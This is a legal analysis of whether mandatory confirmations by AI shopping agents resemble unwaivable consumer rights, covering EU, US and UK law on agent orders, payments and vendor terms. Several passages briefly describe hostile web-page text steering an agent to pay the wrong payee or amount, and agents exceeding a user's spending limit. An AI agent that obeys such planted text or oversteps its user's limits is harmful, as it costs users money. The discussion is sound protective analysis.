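Some waivers affect people who have not agreed to them. For example, all the owners must sign a mortgage waiver. If one spouse could sign alone, a spouse who was impatient for the money could make the other lose their home.

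A customer's rights over electronic transfers probably also protect other customers. A bank that has to bear most of the loss from theft has a reason to invest in fraud detection, which protects everyone with an account. If most customers gave up their rights for a free month of banking, the bank would have less reason to invest, and the customers who had kept their rights would be more exposed to fraud. No single customer would take this into account when accepting the offer. However, these rights also mean that careful customers help pay for the losses of those who write their PIN on their card.

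An equally good argument for making the right to return a suitcase impossible to waive is hard to find. If one buyer gives up returns, another buyer's suitcase is no worse. Buyers who want to keep the right may have to pay more for it, but critics of the rule also start from that effect on price.

### The case for letting buyers give the right up

Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner, in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (2011), treat withdrawal as a trade-off. Buyers learn how much they value a product by having it at home, but the product loses value in the meantime. Some right to withdraw is therefore useful, but Ben-Shahar and Posner argue that the parties should be free to change it because the best balance differs between products and buyers.

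Suppose a suitcase costs €100, the shop can resell a returned one for €80, and return postage is €8. Returning it then recovers €72 of value. A buyer who finds that the suitcase is worth only €20 to them should return it, because keeping it would waste €52. A buyer who values it at €85 should keep it. But with a full refund, that buyer would get back €92 after postage and so would return it, losing €13 of value overall. With a refund of €80, the first buyer would still return the suitcase and the second would keep it. The directive lets the shop charge for careless handling but not for the ordinary loss in value of an opened product. Its exceptions for food, personalised goods and unsealed software cover cases in which that loss would be especially large.

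Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue in *Regulatory Techniques in Consumer Protection* (2013) that mandatory protections in European contract law raise the prices consumers pay, and that many consumers might prefer to keep the money. If 100 people buy a suitcase and ten return it, and each return costs the shop €20, the shop has to recover €200, or €2 from every buyer. If 60 of the buyers would never return anything, together they pay €120 for a right they would gladly give up for a lower price.

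If the shop could sell the right separately, the other 40 would cover the whole €200, or €5 each. The mandatory rule therefore moves €120 from the 60 to the 40. Whether this is fair depends on who is in each group. If frequent returners are mostly well-off people who order three sizes and keep one, the rule moves money from poorer buyers to richer ones. The higher price may also put off a few people who would have paid €100 but not €102.

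If shops sell the right separately, those of the 40 buyers who rarely return things will refuse to pay €5 for it. The remaining buyers make more returns on average, so the price has to rise, and more of them drop out. Economists call this adverse selection. At the extreme, only people who already expect to return the suitcase would buy the right, and it would cost them nearly the full €20. A mandatory rule prevents this because every buyer has the right and shares its cost. However, many American online shops accept returns although no general federal law requires them to, which suggests that the market for returns does not usually collapse.

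The objection is therefore strongest against the right people use most often, which is to return ordinary goods bought online. A clear choice between two prices would meet the concern about unread terms, and no salesperson is in the buyer's home. The objection is much weaker against the Cooling-Off Rule, because the salesperson would be explaining the two prices. It is also weaker for bank transfers, because customers would have to estimate the chance of a fraud they have never experienced and the size of a loss that could empty the account, and their choices would affect other customers' security.

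## What does the law require when software orders or pays for someone?

No general rule in force in the European Union or the United States requires an agent to get a person's approval before it places an order. European payment law comes closest. It often requires a bank to have the payer approve the specific amount and payee, but it has wide exceptions. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed rules for shopping agents, but these would still let users switch off most confirmations.

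When an agent books the prepaid hotel room, the order creates a contract with the hotel, and the payment moves money through a bank or card company. The law treats the two separately, so a bank may refund the payment while the hotel still has a valid claim to the money.

### The European order button

Under Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, an online seller must ensure that consumers explicitly acknowledge, when they place an order, that they will have to pay. If they order by pressing a button, the seller must label it "order with obligation to pay" or use an equally unambiguous phrase. Otherwise the order does not bind the consumer. This rule also covers hotel rooms booked for fixed dates, which are exempt from the right of withdrawal.

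The leading case is Fuhrmann-2, which the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises in a press release, *Contract by electronic means* (2022). A consumer looking for hotel rooms in a German seaside town on Booking.com pressed a button marked "complete booking" but never arrived, and the hotel demanded a cancellation fee of €2,240. The Court held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes the price obvious. As ECC Nederland's *Court of Justice* explains, sellers can choose their own wording if it makes clear that the consumer is agreeing to pay, and national courts decide whether a word like "book" is clear enough. If it isn't, the consumer does not have to pay.

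The button rule is meant to make a person notice when an order starts to cost money. If an agent presses the button, a person might never read the label, and neither the directive nor Fuhrmann-2 settles what happens then.

The agent's click may count as the user's. The booking would then be valid, because the hotel labelled its button correctly and the user chose to order through software. Alternatively, "the consumer" may have to mean a human being, in which case an order that only an agent has acknowledged does not bind the user. That reading would in effect require a human to confirm every online order in the EU.

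The second reading would be hard on sellers, who often cannot tell whether a person or an agent pressed the button. Users could also let an agent book freely, keep the good bookings and refuse to pay for the bad ones. This is because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2024 that consumers may keep a contract that does not bind them. The case was about Conny, a company that recovers excess rent for tenants, and the court also held that the button rule applies even if the duty to pay depends on a later event. Courts may well prefer the first reading because the second is so one-sided, at least where the user has deliberately let the agent buy things.

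On either reading, the duty falls on the seller, not the company that makes the agent, so Article 8(2) does not require ChatGPT to ask before it books. If ChatGPT does ask, and the user approves a stated room and price, the user has at least acknowledged the obligation to pay. But the hotel cannot see the chat where this happens, so in a dispute it would need the user or OpenAI to provide a record of the acknowledgement.

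### Electronic agents in American contract law

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), an American model statute, addresses orders placed by software. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. The drafters had much simpler software in mind, such as automated ordering systems, but in their official comments they anticipated programs that could learn and act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

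Section 14 allows such programs to make contracts. In the version in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. So if a user's agent books a room through a hotel's automated system, the user cannot escape the booking just because no human approved it. A contract can also arise between a program and a person. New York has its own statute, and a federal law on electronic signatures prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

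Section 10 gives individuals some protection against mistakes. Suppose a traveller books directly on a hotel's automated website and types 22 nights instead of 2. The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, which reproduces the rule for that state, lets the traveller undo the booking if the hotel's system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The traveller must notify the hotel promptly after discovering the mistake, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot change this right by agreement, so a clause making all bookings final does not remove it.

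A seller can avoid the problem by giving customers a chance to correct their mistakes. The official comments suggest a confirmation screen that repeats the details before the customer sends the order. The Act does not require such a screen, but a seller that leaves it out risks having to cancel the contract. The European E-Commerce Directive of 2000, by contrast, requires online sellers to give consumers a way to find and correct input errors before they order.

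Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room for a particular weekend and the agent books the wrong weekend. Section 10 covers an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". Here the user's own agent made the error. If the user had typed the wrong date in the instructions, the user would have made the error, but in dealing with their own agent rather than the hotel's.

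The section lets an individual undo a transaction with the party whose system took the order, which here is the hotel. A user might argue that the agent belongs to OpenAI or Google, which is "another person" in the ordinary sense, but neither company's system took the order. The hotel's system may have shown a good confirmation screen, which the agent clicked through. OpenAI's advice to developers lets agents accept a website's own "are you sure?" warnings if the user's first instruction allowed it. The hotel would then have provided the opportunity that the Act requires, even though no person saw it.

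Where section 10 gives no right to cancel, the general law of mistake applies. It may help the customer if the hotel knew or should have known about the error, or if enforcing the booking would be grossly unfair. A hotel should suspect an error when a private traveller orders 200 rooms, but it has no reason to suspect one when the traveller books the wrong weekend.

*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a Legal 500 article by the law firm William Fry, reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recently lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under the federal law against computer misuse. The ruling does not decide who pays for a mistaken order, but it fits the general approach of treating the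 agent as the user's instrument.

### Authentication of payments in Europe

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires a separate check called strong customer authentication for most electronic payments that the payer initiates. Payers must prove their identity with at least two independent factors from different categories: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), or something they are (such as a fingerprint).

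For online payments, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. When the agent reaches the hotel's payment page, the bank shows the user that €600 will go to that hotel, and the user approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The bank then creates a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. If hostile text on the page leads the agent to pay someone else or to pay €900, the code does not work.

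This resembles a confirmation that neither the user nor the agent's vendor can switch off, and it does not depend on the model recognising a payment. But the bank shows only the amount and the payee. For a hotel booking, the user does not see the dates, the room type or whether the hotel gives refunds, and can therefore approve a wrong booking that looks correct on the bank's screen.

The rule also concerns who is authorising the payment rather than whether they have thought about it. An agent that knows the user's password and can read codes sent to the user's phone might be able to complete some forms of authentication alone. Users who give an agent this access could breach their duty to keep their credentials safe, and under European law a grossly negligent payer may have to bear the whole loss from a resulting unauthorised payment.

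Banks and other payment providers can also skip the check in several cases. The most relevant are these:

| Exemption or exclusion | Conditions | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Small online payments | Up to €30 each, until the payments since the last authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number | Place a few cheap orders in a row |
| Low-risk online card payments | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate | Buy the €100 suitcase, if the provider's fraud rate is no more than 0.13% |
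| Trusted payees | The payer has put the payee on a list held by the bank, using authentication | Pay the same shop repeatedly |
| Recurring payments | The same amount to the same payee, with authentication when the payer sets up the series | Keep paying for a subscription |
| Payments initiated by the payee | The payer has agreed in advance that the payee may collect the money; setting this up online normally needs authentication | Trigger later charges to a stored card |

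A €600 hotel room is too expensive for the first two exemptions. It could still fall under one of the others if the user had already approved the hotel or a booking platform. Payers can set up a list of trusted payees if their bank offers one, but they cannot insist that the bank use an exemption, and it may ask for confirmation anyway.

If the bank does not require strong authentication, the payer normally bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. This gives banks a reason to use the exemptions carefully. The rule covers only payments the payer did not consent to. A user who told an agent to find and book a room has probably consented to the payment, even if the agent chose badly. Consent is less clear if the user set a limit of €400 and the agent spent €600. The bank may never have received the limit, and European payment law does not mention software that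 exceeds its instructions.

The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The Commission proposed it in June 2023, and the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The new regulation includes a transition period of more than a year, so the existing rules still govern payments in December 2026. The Commission's draft kept strong authentication and extended the existing eight-week refund right for direct debits to payments initiated by merchants. If the final regulation does the same, a user could recover some charges that an agent triggered on a stored card. But the refund would not cancel the contract with the hotel, and the hotel could still ask for its money.

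### American liability when the consumer gave the agent access

The United States has no general equivalent of strong customer authentication for consumer payments and relies more on limiting consumers' losses afterwards. A bank customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft usually loses no more than $50. The limit rises to $500 for later reports, and a customer who leaves fraudulent transfers on a bank statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose everything taken after those 60 days. These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers.

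Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, password or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority they were given, the consumer is fully liable for the transfers.

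Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, does not have this effect. But a customer who hands the card and PIN to a friend to withdraw $100 is liable if the friend withdraws $600.

This rule is hard to apply to an agent because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If the agent is just a tool, the user initiated the transfer, and if the company that runs the agent initiated it, the user gave that company access. Either way, a user who tells an agent to spend up to $200 on a hotel and finds a $600 payment would probably not have an unauthorised transfer to report. A credit card holder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, but that limit also doesn't cover use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority.

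The user has a better argument that a transfer was unauthorised if an attacker hijacked the agent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance treats a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing account details and then uses them to make it. A malicious web page that makes an agent send money to a stranger is similar, since the attacker had no authority and the user never knowingly gave them access. The bank could answer that the user had authorised the agent that made the transfer. Regulation E was written with people and organisations in mind, and its wording does not resolve this dispute.

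A confirmation can be legal evidence for either the user or the bank. If the user declines, the user has evidence that a later payment lacked authority, though the bank may still rely on the access the user gave the agent. If the user clicks yes without reading, the bank still has evidence that the user authorised the payment.

### Model rules and the Digital Fairness Act

European lawyers began drafting rules for software that orders or pays for someone before shopping agents were common. The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that works on legal reform, adopted model rules on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules start from the principle that a digital assistant's actions count as those of the consumer who uses it, but they also require the assistant's supplier, among other things, to give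 the consumer control over it. They are not binding unless lawmakers or companies adopt them. The institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a follow-up project to produce standard contract terms, which runs until March 2027.

That project builds partly on a 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting, which includes a possible rule for unexpected orders. The other party may not rely on an automated action that the person behind it could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. Under such a rule, a hotel could not hold the private traveller to a booking for 200 rooms, but it could still enforce a booking for the wrong weekend.

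Christoph Busch, a law professor and one of the four people who led the work on the European model rules, then argued for EU legislation. In *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, Tamim (2025) summarises his argument that consumer law has to work when machines carry out transactions, and that a new act would be out of date from the start if it did not account for agents.

The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 26 concerns companies that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. As Legal 500 describes it, consumers would have to choose one of three options when they first use the agent:

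- confirm every contract
- confirm only contracts that meet criteria they set, such as a maximum price
- let the agent conclude contracts without confirmation

Consumers could change their choice at any time. Dolejš adds in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade-press article, that the company would have to record the choice in a form the consumer can keep. When an agent asks for approval, it would first have to give the basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. Consumers would keep all their rights when using an agent, even if they had chosen full autonomy, so someone whose agent bought a suitcase could still withdraw from the purchase.

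For most purchases, the proposal would require companies to offer confirmation but let each user decide whether to have it. If companies have to offer all three options, OpenAI, whose agent always asks before a payment, might have to let European users turn that confirmation off. OpenAI could reply that the rule does not cover its agent, because the agent never concludes a contract without the user. But Dolejš cites the law firm Bristows, which holds that a system remains covered even if the user approves every purchase. Claude in Chrome should have less difficulty, because Anthropic prohibits it from buying anything.

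Article 26(4)(b) contains one confirmation that the user could not switch off. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and obtain the consumer's approval. For example, if a booking site pays the provider €30 for each reservation, the agent would have to disclose the payment and wait for approval, even if the user had asked never to be interrupted. An agent funded only by subscriptions could book the same room for this user without asking.

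Confirmations in today's products, such as OpenAI's agent, guard against mistaken payments, whereas Article 26(4)(b) would require the agent to stop because its recommendation may serve someone other than the user. This rule should also be easier to enforce in software, because the provider knows which sellers pay it and can check each purchase against a fixed list, without relying on a model to interpret the screen. The risk is that a provider that earns commissions from most large shops would ask about nearly every purchase, and users would stop reading the disclosures.

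None of this is law yet. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for some large cross-border breaches. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments, cites a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest. In the same collection, Busch welcomes the rules on shopping agents as a way to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Article 26 does not cover financial services, so an agent that buys shares or insurance would need other rules.

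### What British regulators expect

The United Kingdom is relying on existing law for now. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses that use AI agents, along with a wider policy paper, on 9 March 2026, according to TLT's *Agentic AI*. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* reports that the CMA does not favour sweeping new rules at this stage because they could be "heavy-handed".

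The regulators became more active in the autumn, as companies prepared to release personal agents in the UK. On 30 October the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the regulators for data protection and communications, issued *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing rules apply to these agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers to set out what it expects of the companies that offer these agents.

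Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later. The CMA (2026) said in response the same day that companies must give consumers clear information about such agents, must not mislead them or leave out anything important, and must use fair terms. A company therefore risks misleading its customers if it advertises an agent as always asking before it pays when it knows that the agent often does not. But these duties do not require the company to make the agent ask.

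The FCA, which supervises financial firms, went a little further on 30 November. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the regulator called for clear limits on what agents may do and gave firms examples of good and poor practice. A firm could set limits without requiring confirmations, for example by capping an agent's spending and letting it act freely below the cap. The examples of good practice are also weaker than a rule, although a firm that ignores them may find it harder to show that it has met its existing duties to consumers.

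### Vendors' terms on responsibility

Google tells users of auto browse that they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Anthropic's safety pages have similar wording. This could mean either that the user has to honour contracts the agent makes with sellers, or that the user cannot claim compensation from the vendor. The law treats these two meanings very differently.

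Google's terms are roughly right about the user's position towards a hotel. American law lets an electronic agent create a contract that binds its user, and European courts may well reach the same result. But an agreement with Google does not remove the user's rights against anyone else. The buyer of a suitcase can still withdraw from the purchase, and a European hotel with an unclear order button still cannot demand payment. Google's terms also cannot take away an American customer's rights against a bank under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which forbids waivers of those rights in agreements with anyone. But those rights may not help the customer, because the Act may not count the agent's payment as unauthorised.

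The statement protects the vendor less in Europe than in the United States, where companies have more freedom to limit their liability by contract. Auto browse is part of Google's paid AI plans, and in the UK a company that supplies a paid service cannot exclude its liability for failing to use reasonable care and skill. Standard terms that are unfair to consumers are also unenforceable under British and EU law. A statement that made users pay for every fault in the agent, including those Google could easily have prevented, would be open to challenge under these rules.

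The user would still have to show that Google did something wrong. One mistaken booking does not prove a lack of care, particularly when Google has called the feature experimental and warned that it might buy things without permission. A user of Claude in Chrome would have a simpler case, since Anthropic describes the extension as unable to make purchases. British law requires paid digital products to match their description, and the seller cannot use contract terms to avoid that duty.

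EU law may soon treat deletions more strictly than purchases. The new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and manufacturers cannot exclude their liability under it by contract. Individuals can claim compensation under it for the destruction of data that they do not use professionally, but not for purely financial losses. If a defective agent permanently erased a family's photographs, its manufacturer could have to pay for their recovery or for the resulting loss, but the directive would not cover the cost of a hotel that the agent booked for the wrong weekend.

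## How closely does a mandatory confirmation resemble an unwaivable right?

A mandatory confirmation treats consent much as an unwaivable right does, in that both protect people who have said they don't want the protection. They differ in who owes the protection, when it takes effect and whom it guards against. The comparison also fits some actions better than others.

### An early yes does not settle every later case

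Suppose the user in the hotel example gives the instruction on Monday and the agent finds a room on Thursday. Mondaq's *Contracting by agent when the agent clicks who assents* raises the question of whether the user's acceptance is the earlier configuration of the agent or the agent's later click. The European right of withdrawal similarly lets a buyer who accepted "no returns" at the checkout decide again once the suitcase arrives. With a mandatory confirmation, Monday's general permission is not enough, and the user decides on Thursday, when there is an actual hotel, date and price. In both cases the person can go ahead, but cannot decide in advance for every later case.

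The delay is useful because people don't foresee everything they are agreeing to. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for shopping agents, describes an agent that had to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page listed a nightly rate and said it included a mandatory charge, but did not mention tax, so the agent could not tell whether the stay fitted the budget even after reading the whole page. It could turn the offer down only because the page stated the cancellation rule exactly. A user who sets a budget probably thinks that settles the question of price. A good confirmation would show the user that the total is unknown, whereas an agent working alone has to refuse the room or risk exceeding the budget.

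Both protections also apply to people who don't need them. A buyer ordering a third identical suitcase has the same right to return it as a first-time buyer, and a user who has specified the hotel, the dates and the price gets the same confirmation prompt as one who typed "sort out the trip". *Preference Is Not Permission* explores the opposite approach, personalising when an agent buys without asking.

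However, adverse selection can drive up the price of a return right that a shop sells separately, and confirmations have no similar problem. If a careful user switches them off, a careless user's confirmations take no longer to answer and protect no less. One of the better arguments for making consumer rights mandatory therefore applies only weakly to confirmations. The nearest equivalent is that attackers gain more from planting hostile text on web pages when more agents act without asking, so users who switch confirmations off may encourage attacks on everyone else. The size of this effect is hard to estimate.

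### Who is bound, and when

A statute binds the trader, so if a shop refuses to refund the suitcase, the buyer can sue and an authority can fine the shop. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that under the Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, breaching any of the new digital fairness duties would automatically count as an unfair practice. A user whose agent skips a confirmation has no such claim unless the vendor promised to ask or some other duty applies. The vendor can also drop the confirmation, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it let some Claude Code users turn off the prompt before critical deletions.

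Timing matters at least as much as legal force. The right of withdrawal applies after the purchase, so the buyer of a suitcase only has to act if they change their mind. With a mandatory confirmation, every user who still wants the room has to answer before the agent books it, and one who is asleep may lose the last room.

In this respect a confirmation is closer to the American waiting period for some home-secured loans, which borrowers can waive in an emergency by signing a statement. A similar waiver for agents might let a user write, "Book the last room at this hotel for Friday, up to €600, without asking, because I'll be on a flight." Under OpenAI's advice to developers, such pre-approval is not enough for payments, so its confirmation is stricter than the mortgage rule on this point.

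### Protection from one's own agent

Consumer law mostly protects people from the other party to a contract. In the hotel example, where the hotel has done nothing wrong, the confirmation protects the user from their own agent, which may have picked the wrong weekend, or from someone who has misled the agent.

Lawmakers usually deal with that problem by placing duties on the representative. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that the American senator Mark Warner supports a draft bill, published in June 2026, that would make AI agents operate like fiduciaries, who must put their client's interests first. A fiduciary does not necessarily have to ask before each step. A client can normally give a human travel agent wide authority to book without checking first. By that comparison, a confirmation should be a default rule that the user can change.

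The vendor does not always represent the user loyally, though. If it earns a commission from a booking site, it partly serves the seller's interests, which strengthens the case for an unwaivable protection. In such cases, the Digital Fairness Act proposal would require approval whatever the user has chosen.

Users who dislike an agent's confirmations can also choose another agent. A buyer in the European Union cannot waive the right of withdrawal at any shop, and can avoid it only by buying from a private individual, whom the directive does not cover. Switching is easy for a programmer who wants an agent to delete files unattended, but harder for someone who wants one to pay for a hotel room in a browser, because OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all describe some stop before a payment. An open-source agent such as OpenClaw might pay without stopping, but a user who lacks the skill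 to set one up safely has little choice.

### Purchases: returns for the suitcase, formalities for the room

Suppose the agent also orders a €100 suitcase in the wrong colour. A European buyer can send it back for perhaps €8 in postage, whether or not anyone approved the order. A confirmation would save the €8 and a trip to the post office. For returnable goods, the right of withdrawal is the closest legal parallel to a mandatory confirmation, but it also makes the confirmation less necessary.

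*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues more broadly that mistaken purchases are in nobody's interest, including the seller's and the bank's, and that there is no reason for existing systems for authenticating payments and handling returns to disappear. If an agent company causes too many returns or chargebacks (card payments that the bank reverses), sellers and banks can refuse its agents' requests. This argument is persuasive for the suitcase but less so for the prepaid room. The hotel supplies exactly what the agent ordered, so the bank has no obvious ground for reversing the payment, and the hotel may lose nothing from the mistake.

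The prepaid room has no right of withdrawal, and formal requirements are a better comparison. Many legal systems require a particular form for commitments that are serious or hard to undo, such as a signed document for the sale of land. The form makes people pause before they commit, and it leaves evidence. The parties usually cannot agree to skip it, but they only have to complete it. A confirmation works in much the same way, since it comes before the commitment and the user only has to say yes. The European order button is a mild example of such a formality.

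However, a confirmation lacks the main legal effect of a formality. A court will often refuse to enforce a land sale if the parties omit the required document, but a hotel booking may well still be binding if the agent omits its confirmation. The user is therefore delayed as by a formality, but doesn't get its protection in court. A confirmation is also weaker evidence of what was agreed. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that, at the moment of decision, the agent holds the only record of the terms the website displayed. A confirmation that copied the dates, price and cancellation rule into the chat would preserve them for the user, but the hotel could still dispute what its page had shown.

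Formal requirements can also be met in advance. In many American states, an agent who signs a contract that has to be in writing needs written authority from the client, but the client can give it beforehand. This suggests that written permission naming the hotel, the dates and a maximum price could replace a later confirmation of the booking, though "Book us something nice" would not be enough. The comparison therefore supports requiring specific written consent more clearly than it supports requiring a last-minute confirmation.

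An unwaivable right in American law already gives companies a reason to ask users for confirmation. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people undo some mistaken orders, and they cannot waive that right. Because of this, Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* advises companies to build human review into agents that make transactions. The measures it mentions include confirmation prompts and purchase limits. The right may not cover mistakes by the user's own agent, so adding a prompt may be a precaution rather than a legal duty.

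### Messages: the interests of other people

Under Article 3, the *Consumer Rights Directive* applies only to contracts between a trader and a consumer, mainly those in which the consumer pays, so it gives no right to take back an email to the other guests.

The best legal idea here is the protection of third parties. If the agent copies one guest's passport number into an email to everyone, that guest may suffer the harm without having chosen maximum autonomy. Calabresi and Melamed had this kind of harm to outsiders in mind. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* also treats non-commercial activity as a separate concern, and gives defamation and misinformation as examples. Such harms can be harder to undo than a purchase that a shop can take back, because a correction may not reach everyone who read a false accusation.

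But the agent asks the user for approval, not the guest, so a user who wants to embarrass a friend can say yes. A strict equivalent of the mortgage waiver, which every owner must sign, would require the guest's consent before the agent sent the passport number. An ordinary confirmation can still catch a message that the user did not want to send. That protects the guest whenever the user cares about the guest's privacy, which is probably most of the time.

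This justifies stopping before some messages and not others. An agent has good reason to stop before it sends someone else's personal details, makes an accusation or writes to a large list of strangers, but much less reason before it tells four friends when the train arrives. Anthropic's Chrome extension comes fairly close to this distinction, because its most autonomous mode stops for potentially sensitive information but not for messages as such. The match isn't exact, since a false accusation may contain no sensitive information.

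### Deletions: perhaps no legal equivalent

The old travel files belong to the user, nobody pressured the user into buying them, and nobody else needs them. People can generally throw away their own belongings, and consumer law gives them no right to reverse the decision if they regret it. The nearest unwaivable protection is probably the claim for destroyed data under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, but it covers losses caused by defective software and does not protect people from their own instructions.

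A deletion prompt is more like the safety catch on a power tool than an unwaivable right. The catch guards against slips that are easy to make and may do permanent damage. It has no bearing on whether the owner is free to use the tool, and a manufacturer could reasonably offer professionals a version without it. Anthropic similarly lets users opt out of confirmations for critical deletions, though it recommends doing so only in isolated environments.

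The answer changes if other people have an interest in the files. If the folder holds the only copies of the other guests' photographs, deleting it is more like sending the email with the passport number. An agent often cannot tell this from a folder's name, which is a practical reason to ask for confirmation of more deletions than the legal comparison would justify.

### Should the law require human approval?

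*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) makes one of the clearest legal proposals of 2025 and 2026 for mandatory approval, based on the degree of human involvement. If consumers review each purchase, they have a last chance to catch a bad decision, and fairly light disclosure rules may be enough. If the agent buys alone within preset limits, Busch thinks its design needs stronger safeguards, which might include "mandatory circuit-breakers" such as a fresh confirmation above a certain value or for certain kinds of product.

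In the same paper, Busch also suggests clarifying that an agent may acknowledge the obligation to pay on the consumer's behalf, which would settle the uncertainty about the European order button. Together, the two suggestions would let an agent buy cheap things by itself but require it to ask about expensive ones. With a threshold of €300, for example, it could order the suitcase by itself but would have to ask before booking the room.

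A threshold based only on value would have gaps. An agent could book five rooms at €250 each, spending €1,250 without asking for confirmation, unless the rule added up related purchases. A threshold would also not cover emails or file deletions. A rule for certain categories, such as expensive non-refundable bookings, would match the reasoning behind legal formalities more closely, since it would apply where the buyer cannot easily undo the purchase.

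Other proposals put the duty on the seller. The law firm Pinsent Masons argues that British law requires consumers to understand key information, such as their cancellation rights, when they buy, and that giving this information only to an agent is probably not enough. It suggests that retailers could require agents to send back confirmation from the human consumer. If retailers did this, the confirmation would be much more like a mandatory rule, because users could not avoid it by switching to another agent.

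Consumer bodies and regulators have made less specific demands. The Portuguese consumer organisation DECO (2025) says that people often don't realise they have entered into an automated contract, and calls for explicit consent mechanisms. According to iubenda's *AI agents are shopping on your behalf*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has said that high-risk actions call for mandatory confirmation. This goes further than the authority's general duties of fairness and clear information, but it isn't a statutory requirement. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), a leader of the European Law Institute's work on digital assistants, lists human review of significant decisions as a guiding principle for automated decision-making. This principle doesn't necessarily require prior approval, because review can happen after a decision.

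Critics worry about rules that assume a person is always present. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) argues that outdated rules, written for systems that people operate, could slow consumer adoption and innovation in the United States. Mandatory approval would add another such rule. An agent that watches hotel prices overnight is much less useful if it has to wake its user to approve a booking.

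An early draft from the European Law Institute's project, presented at the University of Reading (2023), went in nearly the opposite direction. It would have given consumers a right to use digital assistants to make contracts with traders, and a term that waived or restricted this right would not have bound them. A hotel that accepted only bookings confirmed by a human might have violated that right. But the draft dealt with traders' terms and websites, so it would not obviously have prevented an agent's vendor from adding a confirmation.

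In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose a mandatory "off button" that would let users stop automation for purchases with personal, cultural or political significance, such as gifts. Vendors would have to provide the button, but users would decide when to press it. This preserves choice but relies on users to foresee the problem. The button could help someone choosing a birthday present, who already knows that the choice matters, but not someone who doesn't realize that their agent is about to book the wrong weekend.

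It is also unclear how much approval would achieve. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market in which shopping agents favour products in certain positions, and the platform and sellers learn to exploit this. It represents human oversight by having consumers sometimes ignore the agent's recommendation and choose the best product themselves. If they do so 10% to 20% of the time, which the paper considers potentially realistic, the harm falls by only 9% to 20%. At 50%, it falls by 59%. The paper concludes that human oversight is insufficient as the main defence and that correcting the agents' bias would be better.

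If anything, the model overstates how well confirmations of this kind protect users, because a user who sees one hotel and a yes button does not automatically know which hotel would have been best. But it concerns steering rather than mistakes. A user who cannot tell that a better hotel exists may still notice the wrong city or a price of €6,000. The result is a good reason not to rely on approval to protect against conflicts of interest, but it is less relevant to prepaid bookings that go wrong.

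The history of cookie banners suggests that mandatory confirmations could also turn people against the rules requiring them, if they appeared before every small purchase. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, an article about off switches for addictive features, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes that companies turned consent to cookies into an obstacle course, and that people's frustration then became an argument against the privacy rules themselves. Busch's version would run less of this risk, because most people do not book expensive, non-refundable hotel rooms every day.

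## Is it paternalistic to ask a user who has chosen not to be asked?

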